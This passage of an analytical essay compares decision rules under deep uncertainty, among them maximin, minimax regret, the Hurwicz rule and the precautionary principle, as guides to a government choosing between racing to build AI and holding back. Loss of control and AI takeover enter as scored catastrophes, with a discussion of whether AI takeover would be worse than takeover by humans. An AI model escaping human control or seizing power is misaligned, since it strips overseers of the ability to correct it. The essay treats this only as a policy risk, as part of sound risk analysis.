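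The other catastrophe, losing control of AI, is just as hard to score because it need not mean extinction. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares a world ruled by AI with one ruled by a person or small group who used AI to seize power. It notes that people willing to take over the world are likely to be unusually callous and may be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely of AI systems. But an AI takeover would suggest that attempts to give the systems good values had failed badly, and nobody knows what values they would have instead. The essay leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse, though it warns that future training may reward success at tasks much more than kindness. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay recalls that several people who had considered the question reached the opposite conclusion.

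These arguments mostly compare how bad the catastrophes would be on average, but strict maximin requires comparing the worst version of each. The worst version of domination might be a permanent regime that tortures people, which many would consider worse than extinction. The worst version of loss of control might involve comparable suffering. There is hardly any evidence about which of these two worst cases would be worse.

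Some writers avoid ranking human extinction against permanent global totalitarianism by treating both as examples of the same kind of risk, as Bloom, Pace and colleagues do in *Existential risk*. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk by the loss of value ties the field to one group's values. It recommends studying the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. Researchers may be able to do that, but a government that uses maximin cannot, because it has to know which outcome is worse before it can apply the rule.

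A third feared outcome is that humanity never builds advanced AI. Bostrom's definition of existential disaster includes "technological arrest", a permanent failure to develop technological civilisation. He also wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could help with other dangers. If a permanent ban on advanced AI counts as a catastrophe, Restraint scores 0 in all four states. Leximin would then pick Race, but maximin would still rank the two equally, even though Race is never worse and is far better in states 1 and 2. Many people would reject that score for Restraint, since a world with today's technology could still contain billions of good lives. The score would also be wrong for a temporary pause.

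### Excluding scenarios, refining descriptions and restricting the rule

A government could try to rescue maximin by ignoring scenarios below some threshold of plausibility. This excludes the collapse of the vacuum, on which Bostrom's original example depends. But it breaks the tie between Race and Restraint only if the government excludes the right scenarios. As the table above shows, excluding only state 4 leaves the tie in place when both catastrophes score 0.

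Excluding state 4 alone is also hard to justify. A government that believes the rival might race, and that AI developed at speed might be uncontrollable, needs a reason to think the two will not happen together. It could argue that the rival would notice the warning signs and slow down for its own sake. It could also argue that the rival is too far behind to build such dangerous systems, but a rival that far behind would also be less likely to dominate anyone, making state 2 less credible.

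Whether a threat meets a threshold can depend on how analysts divide it into scenarios. Loss of control through one company's system in a particular month is very unlikely, as is any other scenario that detailed. If the threshold applied to each scenario separately, an analyst could exclude any threat by dividing it finely enough. The threshold therefore has to apply to loss of control as a whole and to rival domination as a whole. Someone must still decide how much evidence a threat needs to meet it.

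Finer descriptions of the outcomes would prevent most ties, since two catastrophes are rarely equally bad, but tiny differences can then determine the recommendation, as the extra point for a few good years did. If analysts describe the states more finely, they need a rule for where to stop. Gustafsson considers a principle on which two states are distinct if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. This would give analysts a reason to divide state 3, because a law requiring human approval of important decisions might stop people from gradually handing control to AI but would do little against systems that actively resisted. It would also divide state 2, because a defence against military attack may be useless against economic pressure. Gustafsson expects that the principle would enormously increase the number of states, and he does not offer it as a solution.

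The most cautious change to the rule is to use maximin only when one policy's worst case is far worse than the other's, as Sunstein suggests. A one-point difference would then no longer decide between racing and restraint. A government that considers lasting tyranny far worse than extinction would still get a recommendation to race, provided that racing reliably prevents domination. If it instead considers extinction far worse than tyranny, it would get no recommendation unless it could dismiss state 4, because both policies would otherwise have the same worst case.

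When options have roughly equal downsides, Sunstein proposes comparing their best cases instead, a rule known as maximax, and choosing an option if its upside is immeasurably better. In the four-state example, the best scores are 100 for Race and 80 for Restraint, so maximax favours Race, though 80 is hardly so much worse that the choice is obvious. Maximax also shares the defect that maximin had in the safety programme case. It gives a government no reason to prevent a catastrophe in state 3, because doing so leaves Race's best score at 100.

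## Rules that use probability ranges or regret to break the tie

Maximin ties Race and Restraint because it doesn't use anything a government knows about likelihoods. Officials who can't agree on a single probability may still agree on an upper limit, and that can be enough to break the tie.

In the four-state example, let *p* be the chance that AI is uncontrollable at racing speed, and *q* the chance that the rival races. Race ends in catastrophe in states 3 and 4, so it fails with probability *p*. Restraint ends in catastrophe in states 2 and 4, so it fails with probability *q*. Suppose officials agree that the upper limit for *p* is 0.30 but disagree about the upper limit for *q*. The 0.30 figure is invented, like the scores.

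### Minimising the highest credible probability of catastrophe

The simplest rule is to pick the policy whose highest credible probability of catastrophe is lowest. If *q* could be as high as 0.60, the rule picks Race, because 0.30 is less than 0.60. If *q* is at most 0.20, the rule picks Restraint.

This rule is a cautious version of maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. The two rules would be identical if officials had one agreed figure for *p* and one for *q*, and counted both catastrophes as existential. Maxipok does not specify what to do with a range, whereas this rule uses the end of the range that is worst for each policy. Bostrom also recognised moral aims other than preventing disaster.

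Safety work counts in an option's favour under this rule, but not under maximin. With the earlier safety programme, which keeps a government's own systems under control but does nothing about the rival's, racing fails only in state 4. If *p* and *q* are independent, with upper limits of 0.30 and 0.20, the highest chance of failure falls from 0.30 to 0.06, and the rule recommends racing with the programme instead of Restraint.

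One weakness is that the rule ignores the lower end of each range. Suppose *p* is between 0.01 and 0.30, and *q* is between 0.28 and 0.29. The rule picks Restraint because 0.29 is less than 0.30, even though Race might be far safer and would be at most slightly more dangerous.

The rule also ignores how good the outcomes are when catastrophe is avoided. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes this objection to maxipok with a bioterrorism example in which governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. Maxipok recommends the world government, even though this gives up 5% of the value for certain to avoid a 1% chance of losing everything. The essay accepts that maxipok would be sound if likely futures were all either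 extremely good or nearly worthless. The four-state table comes fairly close to that, because every score is either 0 or at least 80. But the differences between 80, 90 and 100 can still matter when *p* and *q* are close.

### Maxmin expected utility

Maxmin expected utility does count those differences. Economists call the score of an outcome its "utility." For each policy, the chooser works out the expected score under every credible set of probabilities and keeps the lowest. The rule picks the policy whose lowest expected score is highest.

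Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate the rule with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg in their 1986 working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published in a journal in 1989. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People tend to prefer urn A whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this, because black and red would both have to be less than 50% likely. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities for urn B and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If the share of black balls could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the lowest expected value of a bet on either colour is $40 for urn B, compared with $50 for urn A.

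They also prove that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if following this rule with some set of probabilities. One condition is that if two bets are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. This makes sense with urn B, because someone who tosses a fair coin to choose a colour has an even chance of winning, whatever colours the urn contains. The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, but it derives the set of probabilities from a person's choices, so a government can't use it to decide which probabilities are credible.

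In the four-state example, if *p* and *q* are independent, the expected scores are:

- Race: (1 − *p*) × (100 − 10*q*)
- Restraint: 80 × (1 − *q*)

The expected scores for Race and Restraint both fall as *q* rises, and the score for Race also falls as *p* rises, so both scores are lowest when the probabilities are at their upper limits. If *Q* is the upper limit for *q*, and *p* is at most 0.30, the lowest expected score is 70 − 7*Q* for Race and 80 − 80*Q* for Restraint. Restraint's lowest score is higher than Race's only if *Q* is below 10/73, or about 0.14.

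| Upper limit for *q* | Highest probability of catastrophe (Race, Restraint) | Policy with the lower probability | Lowest expected score (Race, Restraint) | Maxmin expected utility picks |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30, 0.60 | Race | 65.8, 32 | Race |
| 0.20 | 0.30, 0.20 | Restraint | 68.6, 64 | Race |
| 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10 | Restraint | 69.3, 72 | Restraint |

The two rules disagree when the upper limit for *q* is 0.20. In the worst credible case, Restraint avoids catastrophe with probability 0.80 and then scores 80, for an expected score of 64. Race avoids it with probability only 0.70 but then scores 98 on average, for an expected score of 68.6. Maxmin expected utility therefore ranks Race higher because it averages 18 more points when catastrophe is avoided, even though its risk of catastrophe is ten percentage points greater.

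Many people would reject that trade if the catastrophe were human extinction. They could keep the rule but give catastrophe a lower score. If both catastrophes score −900 instead of 0, the rule picks Restraint whenever the upper limit for *q* is below about 0.29. As the score for catastrophe falls further, the threshold approaches 0.30, and the two rules agree. The rules differ only to the extent that ordinary gains can compensate for a higher risk of catastrophe.

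With the original scores, the assumption that *p* and *q* are independent matters little. If officials allow for any connection between them, such as a rival that races only when AI looks controllable, the threshold for *Q* moves from 0.137 to 0.143.

Officials may be unwilling to give even an upper limit. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022), a paper on energy infrastructure planning, points out that planners can instead rank scenarios by likelihood. Suppose a government will say only that state 1 is at least as likely as state 4, and that state 3 is at least as likely as state 2. Restraint then has an expected score of at least 40, because at least half the probability must fall on states 1 and 3. Race could score 0, because all the probability might fall on state 3. The rule therefore picks Restraint. If the government instead thinks state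 2 is at least as likely as state 3, Race has an expected score of at least 45 and Restraint could score 0, so the rule picks Race.

The rule doesn't help a government that can't exclude or rank any probabilities. Every set of probabilities is then credible, so a policy's lowest expected score is its worst score, and the rule becomes maximin again. Even when the rule does help, it has the same weakness as the simpler rule, because evidence that raises the lower end of a range doesn't change the choice.

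### The Hurwicz rule

The Hurwicz rule uses no probabilities at all. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, proposed it in 1951 for cases where evidence is too sparse to support them. The chooser gives a weight *w* to the best score of each policy and the remaining weight to its worst:

*w* × best score + (1 − *w*) × worst score

A cautious chooser gives the best case a small weight, *w*. If *w* is 0, the rule is maximin, and if *w* is 1, it is maximax. In the four-state example, the worst scores are both 0, so Race gets 100*w* and Restraint gets 80*w*. Race wins for any *w* above 0, even when the worst case gets 99.9% of the weight, because equal worst scores don't affect the ranking.

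The rule also ignores everything between the best and worst cases. Suppose a new defence stopped the rival from dominating, so that Restraint scored 80 in state 2 as well. Restraint would then fail in only one state and Race in two, but the rule would still pick Race because it scores 100 in state 1.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, explains that Hurwicz derived this neglect of the middle cases from conditions that look harmless. One is that it doesn't matter which states receive which scores. Another, which Maskin favoured, is that dividing a state in two doesn't change the choice. With two states, the first condition makes scores of 0 and 100 exactly as good as scores of 100 and 0. Dividing the first state in two turns these options into 0, 0, 100 and 100, 100, 0. By the second condition they must still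 be equally good, even though one scores 100 in a single state and the other in two. A commenter on the post concludes that anyone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the middle cases.

In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the legal scholar Farber (2022) criticises 2003 guidance in which the White House budget office told agencies to present several scenarios when they couldn't quantify a risk, but gave little advice on what to do with them. He considers maximin "a blunt tool", especially when precaution is expensive, and prefers a related rule called α-maxmin. This rule averages the best and worst *expected* scores across the credible models, so it can use probability ranges.

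When the probabilities are ranges, a government's caution again affects its choice. Suppose *p* is between 0.05 and 0.30, and *q* is between 0 and 0.10. The expected score is then between 69.3 and 95 for Race, and between 72 and 80 for Restraint. Restraint has the better worst case, but a government that weighs the worst case against the best picks Restraint only if it gives the worst case more than about 85% of the weight.

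Farber likes the method because an official only has to answer three questions: what the best plausible outcome is, what the worst plausible outcome is, and how optimistically to balance the two. The arithmetic is simple enough for politicians and the public to follow, and elected or appointed officials make the value judgements openly instead of leaving them to experts. But two officials with the same evidence can choose differently because one gives the worst case 80% of the weight and the other gives it 90%, and no evidence about AI can show which is right.

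### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage published an analysis of minimax regret in 1951. A policy's regret in a given state is the difference between its score and the best score any available policy gets in that state. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret across states is smallest. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that maximin considers only the worst outcome, whereas minimax regret considers the worst outcome compared with what was achievable.

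In the four-state example, Race has no regret in states 1 and 2, where it is the better policy. Its regret in state 3 is 80, because Restraint scores 80 there and Race scores 0. Restraint has a regret of 20 in state 1 and 90 in state 2. Both policies score the same in state 4, so neither has any regret there. The largest regret is 80 for Race and 90 for Restraint, so the rule picks Race.

Dropping state 4 is an advantage of minimax regret. For the same reason, Bostrom's collapse of the vacuum doesn't affect the rule's choice, provided that people's last days don't count. Anderson and Zachary consider this one of the rule's main attractions, because planners don't have to base their whole decision on a tiny difference between outcomes in a disaster that hurts them whatever they do. They also tested the rule on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options, and costs drawn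 between 0 and 1. Minimax regret did modestly better than the ordinary minimax rule, with an average cost of about 0.329 compared with 0.343.

Minimax regret can also favour restraint without excluding state 4, which maximin could not do. If loss of control scores 0 and rival domination scores 11, the largest regret for Restraint falls to 79 and the rule picks it. In general, the rule picks Restraint whenever domination scores more than ten points above loss of control. That ten-point threshold is the difference between 90, the score for Race in state 2, and 80, the score for Restraint in state 3, so it has nothing to do with the catastrophes. The same kind of small difference between good outcomes decided the leximin result.

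A more serious problem is that the choice can depend on options that nobody picks. Suppose someone adds a policy that scores 0, 0, 100 and 0 in the four states. It is unattractive, since it succeeds only if AI is uncontrollable and the rival holds back. But it raises the best available score in state 3 from 80 to 100, and this changes the regrets:

| State | Race, two options | Restraint, two options | Race, three options | Restraint, three options | Added policy |
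|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

The rule now picks Restraint. Nothing about racing, restraint or the rival has changed.

Anderson and Zachary prove that this problem is general. If a policy is the single best choice in at least one scenario, someone can always design an extra option that makes that policy the minimax regret choice. An advocate of racing could therefore respond to the added policy by adding another that makes Race win again. Anderson and Zachary are concerned because the UK's National Grid has used minimax regret to decide each year which network projects to start, and firms competing for such projects might propose options to influence the result. They also show that any regret-based rule that avoids the problem and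 meets some technical conditions amounts to maximising expected value with some set of probabilities.

Maxmin expected utility doesn't have this defect, because adding or removing options never changes how it ranks the others (*Choice Structures in Games*, 2023).

A defender of minimax regret can answer that the added policy is relevant if a government could adopt it, because it shows how much better the government could have done in state 3. On this view, the list of options should include only feasible policies, which would exclude ones designed to manipulate the result. But disputes about AI policy are often partly about what is feasible. A verified agreement, or a form of restraint that ends if the rival races, would also change the regrets, and people disagree about whether either would work.

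The rule's advice can also depend on whether measures are considered separately or together. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects that the rule approves individually. When both are considered together, it recommends doing only one, even though their combined cost is just the sum of their separate costs. A government that applied the rule separately to each measure for speeding up AI, such as building more data centres and shortening safety tests, might similarly approve each one and end up with a combination that the rule would have rejected.

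Manski defends a different use of minimax regret, in which a planner divides a population between two options. If doctors don't know which of two treatments is better, giving each treatment to some of the patients limits the harm from choosing the wrong one. He and two colleagues have also applied the rule to climate policy, treating each of several climate models as possibly correct. Cutting emissions by an intermediate amount is an obvious compromise, but racing at half speed is a less obvious one because a single uncontrollable AI system could harm everyone, even if only a small part of the AI industry produced it.

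*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) mentions a rule that combines regret with probability ranges by minimising the highest *expected* regret. With *p* between 0.05 and 0.30 and *q* between 0 and 0.10, the highest expected regret is 24 for Race and about 25.7 for Restraint, so this rule picks Race, whereas maxmin expected utility picks Restraint. If new evidence showed that *p* was at least 0.15, the figure for Restraint would fall to about 23 and the rule would switch to Restraint. Unlike maxmin expected utility, it responds to the lower end of the range for *p*. But like other regret rules, it can change its choice when someone adds an option.

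### The regret argument against a pause

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay posted in February 2026, uses minimax regret to argue that pausing AI is always a dominated strategy, however dangerous superintelligence might be. It supposes that countries have agreed to pause and that each must decide whether to defect in secret. Nobody can establish how likely a rival is to defect or to succeed, so the essay compares the largest regrets. If a country keeps to the pause, a rival might defect and gain permanent superiority. If it defects, it might get caught and suffer sanctions or military strikes. The essay treats the first loss as astronomically large and the second as limited, so defecting has the smaller maximum regret. It concedes in a footnote that this might not hold if the punishment were a nuclear war.

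Calling Restraint "dominated" is too strong. In decision theory, one policy dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Minimax regret can select a policy that does worse in some states. In the four-state example it selects Race, even though Restraint is better in state 3, where AI is uncontrollable at speed and the rival holds back. Restraint is dominated only if the government ignores that state.

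A commenter on the essay suggests that people might lose control of AI, so that the AI systems win the race and no country or person does. A country that broke the pause and then lost control would do worse than if it had kept to it, so it may have no temptation to cheat. The commenter adds that the risk may fall as people learn to manage the technology, and that the purpose of a pause is to allow time for that learning.

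The essay's author replies that the argument does take extinction seriously. If winning might bring devastation, it becomes a lottery rather than a clear reward. The author doubts that a pause would reduce the risk in a way that people could agree on, since some may see evidence of safety in the same data that others see as evidence of danger, and also worries that a pause would favour the most reckless countries, because they would be the most likely to defect.

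This reply doesn't make the argument from regret work. The essay assumes the worst about the rival because nobody can know how likely it is to defect. But if nobody can know how likely AI is to be uncontrollable either, the same method requires assuming the worst about that too. Defecting could then lose everything a successful pause would have preserved, so its largest regret is no longer a limited penalty. Which regret is larger depends on how a government scores the two catastrophes, as in the four-state example.

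The concern about reckless rivals is a better argument, but it has mixed implications. If reckless countries are likely to defect, *q* is higher, which counts against Restraint. But a reckless rival is also more likely to build AI it can't control, and in that case racing offers no protection.

### Setting the ranges

Once a government has chosen scores and a rule such as maxmin expected utility, two officials who disagree about racing can argue about whether *q* could be as high as 0.20, which evidence can inform, instead of how cautious a government should be. A rival's chip purchases and data centre construction are relevant to *q*, and tests of whether developers can contain their most capable systems are relevant to *p*. Neither kind of evidence is likely to produce a precise probability, but it might be enough to lower an upper limit.

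Someone still has to choose that limit, and a small change in it can change the result. With *p* at most 0.30, raising the upper limit for *q* from 0.10 to 0.20 switches maxmin expected utility from Restraint to Race. Advocates of racing therefore have a reason to exaggerate how likely the rival is to race, and advocates of restraint to exaggerate how likely AI is to be uncontrollable. If a government treats every estimate from a panel of experts as credible, the highest estimate of each probability becomes its upper limit.

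Climate science has a similar problem. Manski notes that scientists have no agreed way to identify the best climate model, so studies that compare models usually include whichever teams choose to take part, an approach one climate scientist calls "model democracy". The range of results then partly reflects who volunteered. Manski advises basing the list of possibilities on plausible theory and the available data, but there is little data on a contest over superhuman AI.

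Rules without probabilities don't avoid the problem, because someone must choose the scenarios. Anderson and Zachary prove that very few scenarios may determine the result. Suppose a government has to set a single speed for AI development, and in each scenario the outcome gets steadily worse as the speed moves away from that scenario's best speed. Two scenarios are then enough to determine the minimax choice, however many the government considers. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

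In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that policymakers should go further and estimate the probabilities themselves. Like Harsanyi, he thinks every choice implies some view of the odds, so he calls deep uncertainty an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. He adds that if a rule needs numbers to decide which threats are plausible, a government might as well use those numbers in a cost-benefit analysis.

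This is a good objection to anyone who claims to know nothing about *p* and then declares that it can't exceed 0.30. But officials who can defend an upper limit may still be unable to defend a single figure, because they may have good evidence against a probability of 0.60 without any reason to prefer 0.10 to 0.20. Phillips-Robins himself warns against relying on the numbers alone when a decision depends on a very small probability of an enormous loss, and wants agencies to support their estimates with a detailed argument in words. An upper limit for *p* or *q* needs the same kind of support, including an explanation of why higher values aren't credible.

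## The charge that precaution forbids everything, and the environmental record

Environmental regulators have argued for half a century about how much evidence of a threat a government needs before it acts. Germany built its environmental policy on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a forerunner of the precautionary principle, in the mid-1970s. By 2003, when Sunstein surveyed the subject in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, variations on the principle appeared in at least fourteen international documents. Advocates of AI restraint who appeal to the principle face the best-known objection to it, that it forbids every option, including the cautious one.

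### Weak and strong versions

The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government can comply while doing very little, because the principle does not require any measure that costs more than it is worth.

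The Wingspread Statement is much stronger. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued it in 1998 after a meeting in Racine, Wisconsin. It calls for precautions against any activity that "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible. The statement also moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity. Turner and Hartzell object in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that it leaves open who must pay for the precautions and what counts as a threat.

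The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that such statements share a structure. Each describes a kind of harm, a level of evidence that the harm might happen, and a remedy. Changing any one of these produces a different principle:

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Anything short of full certainty | No delay in taking cost-effective measures |
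| Wingspread Statement | Any harm to health or the environment | An unproven causal link | Precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| First European Seas at Risk Conference | A serious enough worst case | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |
| Prohibitory version | Substantial harm | An uncertain potential for it | A ban, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk |

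The last row comes from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, who distinguishes four versions of the principle. The Seas at Risk version is closest to maximin, because a bad enough worst case can stop an activity almost regardless of how likely that case is.

Sunstein does not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle. He calls them truisms, but useful ones, because some people do demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation.

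In AI policy, a weak version of the precautionary principle would stop a government from ignoring either loss of control or domination by a rival merely because nobody has proved that it will happen. Since it applies to both risks, it can't settle the choice between racing and restraint.

### Why a strong version forbids everything

Sunstein criticizes a principle that requires regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. To avoid making the principle absurd, he assumes that a threat must have some minimal scientific plausibility. He then needs only one more premise, that regulation can endanger people too.

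Precaution can harm people by depriving them of benefits. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but it also delays drugs that would have saved lives. Regulation can also make people switch to something worse. When the US government was considering a lower limit for arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would force some local water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig private wells, which might contain even more arsenic.

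Such dangers can be as plausible as the ones that prompted the regulation, so they also meet the principle's low standard of evidence. The principle therefore both requires and forbids the government to lower the arsenic limit. A slightly lower limit doesn't resolve the conflict, because it would leave some arsenic in the water and might still close some water companies. Maximin avoids this strict form of paralysis.

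Sunstein thinks the principle seems to guide decisions only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and they often ignore how likely those dangers are. An official who thinks only about AI systems escaping will conclude that the principle requires restraint, while one who thinks only about a Chinese victory will conclude that it requires racing.

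*The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) recommends balancing costs against benefits instead. This is feasible for arsenic, where the stricter limit would cost a little over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives, or roughly $2 million to $40 million per life. People can argue about whether that is too much. Nobody has a comparable estimate of what a year of AI restraint would save or cost.

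### Precautions that create new risks

Sunstein drew on earlier work by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, who edited the 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. They distinguish the target risk, which a policy is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the policy increases. They also ask whether the two risks are of the same kind and fall on the same people. Some substitutes for asbestos cause cancer, for example, so a ban on asbestos may replace one cancer risk with another.

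Trading one risk for another is harder to judge when the harms differ. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union relocated 400,000 people. Sunstein quotes a radiation specialist who thought someone should have weighed the radiation harm the move prevented against the anxiety, depression and suicides it might cause.

Racing and restraint both exchange one kind of harm for another and change who bears it. A country that holds back alone lowers a risk that threatens everyone, but its own people face most of the added risk of domination. A country that races protects its own people from domination but exposes everyone else to a greater risk of uncontrollable AI. Under Graham and Wiener's approach, each government would have to acknowledge the danger it was adding, but would still have no method for comparing the two dangers.

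Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, complains that analysts of such trade-offs count the harmful side effects of regulation but ignore the beneficial ones. Manson quotes the complaint in a review of Steel's book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, and replies that it applies to the people who have used the method so far. A fair analyst could count both kinds of side effect. For AI restraint, the beneficial ones might include a lower risk of war between two powers racing to develop AI.

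### Peterson's incoherence theorem

Sunstein's argument applies only to strong versions of the principle. Martin Peterson published a theorem in 2006 meant to apply to much milder ones. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) explains the theorem and then argues against it.

Peterson divides outcomes into "fatal" ones, which are bad enough to call for precaution, and nonfatal ones. The chooser can say that one outcome is more likely than another but has no exact probabilities. The theorem shows that four conditions cannot all hold:

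- If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, the chooser prefers the other act. This does not apply if the fatal outcomes are negligibly unlikely.
- If a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- If one act does at least as well as another in every state, the chooser does not prefer the other.
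- The chooser can rank all the acts in a consistent order.

The conflict is mainly between the first condition, which is Peterson's version of precaution, and the second, which he calls the Archimedean condition. Suppose a new pesticide formula makes poor harvests more likely but accidental deaths less likely. By the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the likelihood of deaths would make the two formulas equally good. But if that reduction is large enough for precaution to apply, the new formula has to be better. Since Peterson considers the other three conditions reasonable, he concludes that precaution should not be used to choose between actions, though it might still guide what people believe.

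Boyer-Kassem accepts the theorem's logic but disputes its premises. One objection is to the assumption that people can list all the possible outcomes. Many writers think precaution matters most when they can't, as when chlorofluorocarbons, once widely used as refrigerants, unexpectedly damaged the ozone layer. This objection has little bearing on the choice between racing and restraint, because both possible catastrophes have already been identified.

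He also argues that anyone who accepts precaution has already rejected the Archimedean condition. Calling an outcome fatal means that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for it, so the two conditions can be expected to conflict. Precaution is therefore consistent, but it requires refusing any ordinary gain, however large, that brings a sufficiently greater chance of disaster. Harsanyi's traveller could still fly to Chicago if the risk of a crash was negligible, but not if it was slightly above the limit for a negligible risk.

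Boyer-Kassem's most persuasive objection is that Peterson's version of precaution depends only on the single most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant choosing between two procedures. To use invented numbers, suppose the first procedure kills the team in one state, which has a probability of 10%, and the second kills them in five separate states, which have a probability of 4% each. Peterson's condition favours the second procedure because 4% is less than 10%, even though the second procedure's total risk is 20%. If an analyst merges the five states into one, the condition favours the first procedure instead, a weakness it shares with leximin.

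Peterson (2017) replies in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that Boyer-Kassem has not questioned the theorem's validity. Boyer-Kassem (2017) stands by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. The leak example shows that Peterson's condition is a poor statement of precaution, because hardly anyone would accept a 20% risk of death to avoid a 10% risk. A better version would add up all the ways an act could end in disaster. It would be close to the rule of minimising the highest credible probability of catastrophe, and would depend on the same disputed estimates.

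### Steel's consistency test

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel tries to defend a principle that is strong enough to require action but does not forbid everything. He lets governments specify the harm, the evidence and the remedy differently for different problems. One version he favours calls for phasing out or significantly restricting an activity if it could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism.

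He then adds two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that a government should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

Steel explains why some simpler answers to Sunstein fail. Requiring stronger evidence of harm before acting is not enough, because the side effects of a precaution may meet that standard too. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it targets. On this view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, even if overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore a serious side effect. Sandin's approach would let one official ignore China when recommending restraint, and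 another ignore the danger of uncontrollable AI when recommending a race.

A carbon tax is an example of a policy that can pass Steel's test. According to Manson's review, Steel thinks the potential effects of climate change can fairly be called catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely. The tax might reduce world output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which Steel does not consider a catastrophe. The same version of the principle therefore supports the tax without forbidding it. Manson objects that Steel never defines "catastrophe" clearly enough to compare damage to health with damage to the economy.

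The test is harder to pass in the four-state example, because both racing and restraint can serve as precautions. The result depends on which harm the principle covers and which threats meet its standard of evidence:

| Harm the principle covers | Threats that meet its standard | Restraint alone | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe | Both | Fails | Fails |
| Any catastrophe | Loss of control only | Passes | Fails |
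| Any catastrophe | Rival domination only | Fails | Passes |
| Human extinction | Both | Passes | Fails |
| Lasting rule by a rival | Both | Fails | Passes |

In the first row, the principle rules out both restricting the government's AI programme, because the rival might dominate, and leaving it unrestricted, because the AI might escape control. The next two rows show that a government can get an answer by finding only one of the threats plausible.

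The fourth row assumes that uncontrollable AI could kill everyone but that a rival's victory would not. Restraint passes because it adds no risk of extinction, even though it prevents none in state 4. An advocate of racing could dispute this by arguing that a careful country might win the race and stop a careless one. The last row keeps the four-state table's assumption that a country cannot be dominated if it races.

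Steel's test stops governments from using a double standard. An official can't treat expert worry as sufficient evidence of loss of control while demanding proof that China would use a lead in AI to dominate others, or the other way round. But two officials who apply the test honestly can still disagree if one uses the fourth row and the other uses the fifth, because the test doesn't determine which harm to choose. Steel's requirement that uncertainty not be a reason for inaction doesn't settle the disagreement either, because both officials recommend action.

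Steel concludes that the principle cannot justify an action that no version of it can consistently support, and he gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a possible example. In the first row, that would apply to both racing and restraint. The principle might still justify smaller precautions. Better tests of whether developers can contain their systems, for example, would hardly slow a country down, so they could not plausibly cause it to be dominated.

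### The nuclear shutdowns in Germany and Japan

Nuclear power was once a leading example for worst-case reasoning. In 1983 Jon Elster argued for applying maximin to it and dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options". Sunstein wrote in 2024 that nuclear power and genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as examples, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies. Japan and Germany shut down reactors after the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, which let economists study the consequences.

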